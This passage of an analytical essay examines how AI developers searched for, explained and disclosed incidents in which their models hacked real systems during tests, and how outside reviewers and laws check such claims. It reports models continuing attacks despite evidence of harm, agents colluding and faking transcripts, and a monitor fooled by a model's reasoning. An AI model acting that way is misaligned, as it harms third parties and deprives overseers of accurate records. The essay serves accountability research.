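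Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. They included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (the group that tests for dangerous abilities), as well as transcripts from "many" tests unrelated to cybersecurity, reinforcement learning runs, and helper agents. The search could still have missed incidents in tests it left out or in runs that weren't stored. In July Anthropic had written that it "generally" stores the records of benchmark tests, which leaves open the possibility that some are missing.

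Stored transcripts can also be false. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were faked. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their recording tools as carefully as they protect critical security systems. Anthropic states that Claude never tried to conceal its actions in the four incidents. The best check on that claim would be a network log that the model could not edit.

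### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, too many for people to read, in two stages. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

An incident has to get through every stage to be found:

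P(found) = P(on the list) × P(flagged by the scan) × P(recognised by the reviewer)

If these chances were 95%, 90% and 90%, the search would find about 77% of incidents, although each stage on its own looks good.

Making each stage more sensitive would catch more incidents but also produce more false alarms. If the AI reviewer wrongly escalated 1% of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have 92,000 harmless ones to read. At five minutes each, this would take about 7,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. A company that wants an answer within weeks will be tempted to set a stricter threshold for escalation and miss more incidents.

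Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review contained an incident, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including any of them, so searching every run, even imperfectly, was the better choice.

### What finding four known incidents again is worth

Finding all the known incidents again is a test of the wider scan, but a small one. If the scan detects each incident with probability *p*, and the detections are independent, the chance that it finds all four is

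p^4

For p = 0.47, this is about 5%. A scan that misses slightly more than half of all incidents would therefore still pass the test one time in twenty. Statisticians would say that the result gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 47% on the detection rate. The bound rises slowly as the number of test cases grows:

| Test cases, all found | Lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
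| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The true detection rate may well be much higher than 47%. But the four cases are also a biased test, because Anthropic knew about them when it ran the scan and could hardly have accepted a method that missed them. All four came from the same partner's exercises, and earlier searches had already found them. A scan could do well on cases like these and badly on a different kind of incident, such as one in an office task.

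The scan's failure to find anything new is evidence too. Suppose that it really does detect only 47% of incidents, and that five more were hidden in the files. The chance of missing all five would be

0.53^5 ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. So even a rather poor scan makes five or more further incidents unlikely, provided that they are as easy to find as the known ones. It says much less about incidents of a different kind.

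As with the detectors for graded reasoning, planted test cases would give a better estimate, ideally if outsiders who don't know how the search works write them. A developer could also have two teams search separately. If one team finds ten incidents, the other finds eight, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is

10 × 8 / 6 ≈ 13

The teams have found 12 between them, so they have probably missed about one. This estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same difficult cases, which seems likely if both use similar AI models as reviewers.

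### The transcripts that the scan did not flag

The initial scan set aside about 472 million transcripts that Claude never reviewed. Suppose an auditor reads 100,000 of these, chosen at random, recognises every incident and finds none. The auditor could then be 95% confident that the share with an incident is below about 3 in 100,000. Applied to the whole pile, this still allows

472,000,000 × 3 / 100,000 ≈ 14,000

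incidents. That is not an estimate, and nothing suggests that there are thousands. But a check that sounds thorough can't rule them out.

If ten incidents remained, the auditor would need to read about 122 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. It makes more sense to concentrate on the transcripts most likely to contain incidents. If all ten were among 200,000 cybersecurity transcripts, reading 52,000 of those would give the same chance. But this depends on someone judging correctly where incidents are likely, and that kind of judgement went wrong in July.

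### When the reviewer believes the transcript

A transcript usually includes the reasoning of the model under suspicion, and that reasoning can persuade an AI reviewer that nothing bad happened.

Anthropic tested whether its existing safeguards and monitors would have caught the three incidents disclosed in July. It tested its cyber classifiers, which block hacking requests to its released models; auto mode, which checks each action in Claude Code, its programming tool; and its offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, mainly to look for sabotage.

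| | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
| Auto mode, share of actions denied | 55% | 66% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the run, mainly because the model had described the harm |

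The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the three. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

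Removing the reasoning every time would not solve the problem, since the monitor caught the internal research model largely because that model noticed and wrote about the harm it had caused. A developer should therefore search the transcripts both with and without the reasoning, and follow up anything either search finds. The wider scan also used Claude as the reviewer. It found the Mythos 5 incident again, so the reasoning in that case didn't mislead it, but the offline monitor's failure is a good reason not to assume that hidden incidents would be as easy to recognise.

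The same test supports Anthropic's claim in July that the safeguards on its general-release models would have blocked the behaviour. The cyber classifiers stopped all three runs, but they did so within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. The classifiers would also have stopped many harmless exercises, so Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests. When Anthropic ran the classifiers on the models' actions alone, they still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, which is stronger support for the claim.

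### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

A search can show that a model broke into a company's systems without showing why it did. In its July post, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. The harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and alignment means that a model acts as people intend. On this account, the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. The evidence for this was mostly the models' written reasoning.

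By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind. It wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the incidents to misalignment as well as the configuration mistake. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task.

Anthropic reached this view by restarting models from points in the stored transcripts and editing the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the rest of the transcript, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was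 real. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because of an honest mistake about its surroundings, correcting the mistake should have changed its behaviour more.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

The experiments also weakened the most reassuring part of the July post. The internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, and this was partly why Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism". In most of the replays, the model continued the attack. Anthropic now thinks the model may have stopped the first time by luck.

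Anthropic looked for a cause in its training and found no definitive one, but it did admit to a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included tasks that teach a model to accept failure instead of getting around a legitimate obstacle. Employees found the version without these tasks more usable, and Anthropic released that one. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on more of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower means less biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is reasonable evidence that such training helps, but it can't show that the other version would have behaved well in the incident.

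The July counts for the three incidents held up through all this, but the July explanation did not. A developer can avoid this problem by publishing what the records show and labelling the explanation as provisional until someone has tested it. Until then, readers have good reason to be wary of a quick explanation that suits the company.

### Speed against accuracy

Anthropic gives its wish to disclose quickly as the reason for both July mistakes, the incomplete list and the overconfident explanation. It certainly was quick once it had started looking:

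| | First three incidents | Fourth incident |
|---|---|---|
| Happened | From April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Anthropic found it | 24 July | August |
| Told those affected | From 27 July | By 9 September |
| Published | 30 July | 9 September |

The review found the three incidents in a day, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day the review began. Before the review, nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed the January incident for about seven months, or the earliest April incident for about three.

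The affected organisations need to hear about an incident first, because they may need to change passwords and repair damage. The two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected anything themselves, so a delay in telling them would have left them exposed for longer. Notification also improves the evidence, because an affected company can check the developer's account against its own logs.

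Publishing early was probably right. Waiting for a complete account would have meant publishing nothing until September. The public could have waited that long, but other developers would have had less reason to check their own test environments in August. The better way to reduce the risk of error is to say how preliminary the findings are. In a post on 31 August about its own security, METR (2026) wrote that it had made "an initial scan" of its evaluations and "currently" had no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party, and it promised more detail soon. This is a very limited claim, but it would still be true if METR later discovered such a hack.

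A developer's corrections matter as much as its first statement. Anthropic promised in July to update its post if details changed, and in its September assessment it said which July claims it no longer accepted. The day after the assessment came out, Anthropic corrected two details in it. The malicious package had been available for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the internal research model had broken into one neighbouring system, not several. Both errors had made the incidents look worse than they were. The July post had already given roughly one hour for the package, so checking the assessment against that post would have caught the first error.

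A company that publicly corrects its statements invites criticism for the original errors. It would be unfortunate if readers instead rewarded a company that looks consistent because it never rereads what it has said. Dated corrections that leave the original wording visible are among the few signs outsiders have that someone is still checking.

### METR's investigation of the four incidents

Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR in July, and by 9 September the two had signed an agreement. METR is to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. It runs for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend.

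The eight weeks from 9 September ended on 4 November, but METR's list of updates on 23 November included no report on the incidents. The list did include a review of Anthropic published on 5 November, but that review was about how fast AI is accelerating the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that it is separate from the hacking investigation. METR may just have needed more time, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much as it needed. For now, though, the count of four, the result of the wider scan and the new explanation all appear to rest on Anthropic's word.

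According to The Decoder, METR says an investigation of this sort should establish which models acted, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. It should also establish whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. Anthropic has offered answers to most of these questions. METR could contribute most by testing the search independently, choosing which transcripts to read and planting cases that Anthropic doesn't know about.

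### Knowing and telling

An outsider learns of an incident from a developer only if the developer both detects it and discloses it:

P(outsiders hear) = P(developer detects) × P(developer discloses what it detects)

Suppose a company detects 80% of its incidents and discloses half of those, so outsiders hear of 40%. The company is then silent after 60% of incidents, and always silent when there hasn't been one. The reliability ratio of its silence is therefore 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Someone who thought an incident was as likely as not should, after hearing nothing, be only about 63% confident that none happened.

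Better searches increase only the first factor, whereas OpenAI's "wiki incident" concerned the second. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had been almost unused for a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The researchers had rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, which OpenAI did not control.

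Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, had argued a month earlier that the public knew of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have discovered or confirmed them. This fairly describes Anthropic's incidents, which even the affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed. It is less true of OpenAI's, since Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity and outsiders independently found the wiki posts. But outsiders can discover incidents only when an agent leaves traces somewhere public or on a system whose owner is paying attention. Incidents inside a company's own network leave no such traces.

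A company can show its delays by giving four dates for each incident: when it happened, when the company detected it, when it told those affected and when it told the public. A long gap between the first two dates suggests poor monitoring. A long gap between detection and publication means the company knew about the incident but didn't tell the public. It may have a good reason, such as a security hole that others could still exploit, and can state that reason once the hole is closed.

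### The reporting policies of September 2026

After the wiki report, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for when and how it shares such incidents. Gizmodo quotes its promise to publish a framework "in upcoming weeks". OpenAI kept that promise 11 days later, announcing its policy on 16 September. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI said it would now investigate and report misalignment. It also disclosed six examples, in which models had covered up mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet without permission.

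Anthropic announced its own policy in one sentence of its 9 September assessment. It is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour beyond what its system cards contain, with "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". The sentence gives neither the criteria nor a starting date, so nobody could show from that wording alone that Anthropic had broken the promise.

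Both companies have since published material that fits these policies. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. It did not consider any of this a breach, so it was evidently willing to report something less serious. Anthropic said in its 9 September assessment that it planned to analyse the incident in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, and it published the analysis on 23 October.

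On 30 July Anthropic also made a promise with a firmer deadline, to release a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 incident within a week. The September assessment announces the release of that transcript, so it may have been about five weeks late, unless Anthropic had released an earlier version.

These disclosures are evidence that the companies report some incidents, but following a reporting policy means reporting every incident that meets its criteria. OpenAI's six published examples could be all of its serious cases or a selection from hundreds. The tens of thousands of cases reportedly under investigation don't settle this, because most may be minor results of tests meant to provoke bad behaviour.

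To make the policies checkable, each company could publish a short table every quarter, even when it has no major incidents to report. The table would give the number of cases the company opened, how many met its criteria, how many it published, and how many it withheld and why. An auditor could then check a random sample of the cases that the company judged not to meet its criteria. If 59 such cases, drawn from a large number, were all correctly classified, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the excluded cases had been wrongly excluded.

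## Outside reviewers: access, redaction and the right to publish

An outside review makes a developer's statement more credible only if the reviewer could have found the statement false and told the public. For example, an auditor's check of a company's unpublished incidents would not be reassuring if the company had picked the sample or could suppress a bad result. A review's credibility therefore depends on who chooses and pays the reviewer, which records the reviewer sees, whether the reviewer can run tests and question staff, how long the work lasts, and who can cut or block the report.

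### What different kinds of access allow

A reviewer who sees little more than a developer's own report can still test its reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the framing and level of detail of its questions. These objections didn't show that Anthropic's conclusion was wrong.

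Internal records let a reviewer check facts as well as arguments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic supplied for a later version of the same review, including the survey questions, some results from internal monitoring and an internal review of the report. Interviews and experiments can go further by producing evidence that the developer never collected.

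UA.News reports that Anthropic now sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier so far, has access close to an employee's.

### Payment, future access and vetoes

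Donations fund METR, which says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks. But AI companies give it access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR says its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest.

A reviewer's dependence on future access is probably a bigger problem than free tokens, because the reviewer could buy tokens but only the developer can grant access. A reviewer that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism even if it takes no fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) proposes standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. It also proposes that auditors disclose financial ties and that people moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, wait before starting the new job.

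A simple calculation shows how shopping around combines with a veto over publication. Suppose a reviewer gives a favourable verdict 95% of the time when a developer's safety claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The reliability ratio of a favourable verdict is

0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75

so reading one should raise someone's confidence in the claim from 50% to about 83%. A veto doesn't change this as long as there is only one reviewer, because the developer would publish a favourable report whether or not its claim was true. But a veto also lets the developer try again. If it hires three such reviewers, whose errors are independent, and publishes only a favourable report, the chance that it gets at least one for a false claim is

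1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 49%

The ratio falls to about 2, and the reader's confidence to about 67%.

As with a published plan of tests, announcing each review before it starts would mostly solve this. In the same example, a developer that blocked every unfavourable report would publish nothing after 80% of reviews of false claims and only 5% of reviews of true ones. An unpublished report would then be strong evidence against the claim, once the review had been announced. The calculation leaves out that reviewers who know about a veto may soften their reports to get them published.

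### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues also propose a scale for how much a reader has to take on trust after an audit. They call the steps AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline for advanced AI |
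| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Checks continuously, and can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

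An audit's level describes how thorough it is, not its result. A company could fail an AAL-2 audit and pass an AAL-1 audit of the same system, and the failure would be more informative than the pass. The scale would also help readers when a press release says only that "independent experts" reviewed a model.

Testing only the model can miss risks elsewhere in the company, such as weak protection of the weights or a model that only staff use. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover computers and management as well as models. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, which can happen within days. Before publication, the company should be able to correct factual errors without influencing the verdict.

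Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out assessments like these and could benefit from greater demand for them. That's a reason to examine the recommendations carefully, though people who do this work also know best what companies withhold.

Cotra (2026) raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She works at METR but was giving her own views. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Publishing the evidence would also let the public judge the evaluators and make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly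 ones.

Both approaches are useful. An auditor can check today whether a developer ran every test in its published plan, but assessing the claim that "the risk of losing control of this model is low" requires research of the kind Cotra describes.

### Three reviews compared

METR took part in three reviews in the second half of 2026 whose terms differed considerably:

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face, August | Section of Anthropic's risk report, October | Speed of research at Anthropic, November |
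|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | METR and Redwood Research | METR | METR |
| Time | Six days on the premises, after a first plan of two | Desk review of one document | 11 weeks |
| Records | Transcripts and other data from the incident | The risk report only | Extensive internal data, including scores of unreleased models |
| Tests and staff | Some experiments, but none on the main model involved | None | About 15 interviews |
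| Developer's power over the text | OpenAI could redact | Anthropic could veto publication, but did not | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Main weakness | Narrow questions | No way to check the facts behind the report | Most of the best evidence is missing from the public version |

The October review had the least access and, formally, the strongest restriction on publishing. Anthropic didn't use its veto, so readers could at least see METR's opinion. But a reviewer who has only the developer's report can't tell whether the developer left out an awkward fact.

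### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, then invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. The investigators confirmed the break-in and added much more detail. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. All or nearly all had started on tasks from the same hacking test.

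METR also looked for a motive. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test's automated scorer worked, and only rarely seemed to be trying to avoid detection by people. This matters for the faked transcripts described earlier, because an agent that edits its record to satisfy a scoring program is a different problem from one that is hiding from its developer. Such edits can still mislead people who rely on the same records.

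The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just taken part in an attack, but it removed the best way to test explanations of the attack. Anthropic withdrew its explanation of the Claude incidents only after replaying them with the models involved. METR's account of the agents' motives may be right, but nobody outside OpenAI could test it in the same way.

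Time was also short. At one minute each, 70,000 messages and files would take one person about 29 working weeks to read. METR therefore relied heavily on AI for the analysis, and OpenAI paid for the roughly $400,000 worth of tokens it used. METR mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that was involved in the incident in a minor way.

This caused at least one misleading summary, in which an AI analyst described an agent's action without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When METR had a second AI analyst check the case, it suggested that the first might have made the action sound too concerning. METR saw no evidence that either analyst had understated the deception on purpose. Still, an investigator should avoid relying on a model closely related to the one under investigation, and could have a different developer's model repeat part of the analysis.

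Critics thought the terms were far too narrow because OpenAI had limited the investigation to seven questions and to activity between 7 and 13 July, although the agents' misconduct had started earlier and continued afterwards. The investigators were not to examine what had caused the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern or what the agents would have done in slightly different circumstances. Some rejected the word "independent" because OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back.

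OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when its first set of data proved inadequate, extending the two days to six. The investigators were also open about the limits. But the criticism of the scope is fair. A well-founded count of the agents that joined an attack in one week can't show whether similar things happened in other weeks, yet OpenAI could cite the report as proof of its openness.

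Within that scope, METR published much of what it had. According to Cotra, a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can, although METR did not share its code or the prompts it gave its AI analysts. At Anthropic that autumn, by contrast, METR saw a great deal but could publish little of the evidence.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about 27 person-weeks of work. Anthropic provided figures on each stage of training, the computing power it used, its staffing, its models' test scores and its forecasts for future models.

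METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It thinks AI is now responsible for most of the acceleration.

The main published measurement is a combined score from many benchmarks, which METR estimates has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The score's growth has fairly clearly accelerated, but how much depends a good deal on choices that experts could dispute.

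Access to unreleased models changed the estimate. Anthropic had published an earlier estimate of about 1.7 in a system card. Adding the newest internal models, for which an outsider would have had no scores, raised it to about 1.9, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors). The Indian Express lists three such models, whose training ended between July and October.

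The length of the review also mattered. METR looked for bottlenecks that might prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and found no significant ones. But it changed its mind about the state of several bottlenecks as Anthropic gave it more detailed information, and it remains unsure. If the review had ended after two days, METR would have reported one of its earlier views.

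In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR's estimate of the speedup in the company's overall progress is far lower, and METR calls the staff reports hard to interpret. An employee may write code 12 times as fast and then wait days for an experiment to finish. Interviews are useful for finding out what people do, but much less reliable for measuring their productivity.

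Even in this assessment, METR had to trust Anthropic. Lorica points out that METR lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models. It therefore depended largely on figures that Anthropic had produced and chosen to share. The breadth of the data seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, but the assessment covered only one question, and METR could not have ruled out deception.

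### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

During the same work, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report, and saw both the public version and a private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

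These findings are compatible. An early warning threshold is useful only if a model crosses it before the danger is serious, so a model could cross it and still pose little risk. The crossing still matters, because a developer that recognises it late loses some of the warning time. METR wrote only "plausible", so Anthropic may have been right.

Cotra went further in a comment that thezvi quotes. From her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's wording was more cautious, but it concerned the models of 15 July, whereas the assessment covered work up to late October, so the two statements don't contradict each other.

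Anthropic let METR publish the disagreement, which is good evidence that it did not control the conclusions. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also promised a report within weeks on how Anthropic measures up to its own policy. When that report appears, readers can check it for an answer to METR's point about the threshold.

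### The missing evidence

METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". According to thezvi, the cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can therefore learn that METR found no serious bottleneck, but they can't examine its main reasons for that conclusion.

Anthropic told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish said that the details of what is driving the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

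The argument that publication would give competitors a roadmap is serious. If a few techniques explain much of the acceleration, publishing them could lead every competitor to adopt them. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell how much of the removed material would have helped a competitor. The argument would be more convincing if someone other than Anthropic had made that judgement.

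METR's published terms allow it to disclose whether a company has used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The assessment includes a table showing which important evidence METR could discuss and which it could not. METR says some redactions are difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic asked it to remove.

This rule requires only a small concession and helps readers a lot. A heavily cut report could otherwise look the same as a complete one with little evidence. The rule lets readers distinguish the November assessment from METR's earlier study of four companies, in which METR stated that, except as noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. Because someone outside the company has seen what is missing, readers also no longer have to rely entirely on guesswork to choose among Redwood Research's three ways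 of reading a developer's omissions.

But the rule can't replace the evidence. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, given how important the questions are. For the redacted parts, readers have METR's attestation instead of Anthropic's. It is more reliable because METR has less to gain, but it is hardly easier to verify.

Companies may also influence how persuasive a report is without changing its conclusions. METR says that participants in the four-company study decided which non-public evidence it could disclose but "had no editorial control". Suppose a reviewer reaches one conclusion the company welcomes and one it doesn't, each supported by ten pieces of evidence, and the company removes eight of the pieces supporting the unwelcome one. Readers will probably find the welcome conclusion better supported, even though the reviewer wrote every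 word that remains. The reviewer could reveal this by stating how much evidence the company removed for each conclusion.

Reviewers can also say whether they agree with a developer's redactions. For its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and commented on whether removing them was appropriate. It is easier to comment on the removal of five passages than on the removal of most of the evidence in an 11-week study.

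More people could check the evidence without making it public. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. A second group of reviewers could also examine the same evidence and say whether they agree with the conclusions. METR could also publish a hash of the full report now and release the text in a few years, when the techniques are no longer secret.

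METR's embedded team works under narrower terms, agreed separately from the 11-week assessment. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. UA.News adds that METR may describe the nature of each cut and say whether it thinks the cut was justified.

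As written, this is a considerable improvement on a right to remove anything non-public, but much depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets "architecture". It is unclear how much of the evidence Anthropic cut in November would fall into the permitted categories, so the embedded team's first substantial report on the company's research will be a good test.

### When the reviewer gets no access before release

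Unless a law requires outside review, a developer can also avoid a difficult review by not inviting the reviewer. eWeek, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. A statement from Anthropic or the institute would be stronger evidence.

The explanation may be ordinary, such as a tight schedule or a disagreement about safe test conditions, and the report is not evidence that Anthropic was punishing the institute for its findings about the previous model. But the public can't tell which explanation is right if it learns only from the press that a reviewer was absent. In each system card, a developer could list the outside bodies that received the model before release, the date each received it, and which safeguards were switched off. The list should also name any body that tested the previous model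 but did not receive the new one, and give the reason.

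## Penalties for false statements, and statements made under compulsion

Developers can mostly choose which reviewers to give access to, but a court or regulator can demand their records and punish a false answer. American law rarely requires developers to disclose information without being asked. CNA explained in September 2026 that no general federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour they find in a model if it has not yet caused concrete harm, such as a data breach. A false statement can still break state, European, securities or consumer law, depending on its subject and audience.

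### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Large developers, with yearly revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The ban doesn't cover a false statement such as "we did not train on customer data".

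The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely denies an incident without having searched its records is acting in good faith, but a court might well find the denial unreasonable. If courts read the exemption that way, developers would have more reason to search. In the earlier worked example, searching increased the reliability of a denial more than ending all lying did.

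Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fine, which is up to $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

SB 53 also makes some promises enforceable, because a large developer that breaks its own framework risks the same fine. But the developer may change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pledge to pause without breaking this rule, since it published the revised policy. A developer that left such a pledge on its website but ignored it would be liable.

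Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents that SB 53 requires. They must describe the nature of and reason for each redaction, as far as they can without revealing the redacted information, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later check whether a redaction protected a trade secret or just hid something embarrassing.

The reporting duty is narrow. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also qualifies, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Legislators had narrowed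 some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. So a developer could truthfully attest that it had reported every critical safety incident even if it had not reported a hack of that size. Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests, so from January 2027 the public will get only an anonymised yearly summary.

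Readers of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* also worried that a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk rewards companies for not discussing that risk. This seems right for interviews and blog posts. It is less of a problem for system cards, because large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments whenever they release a new model.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

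New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations.

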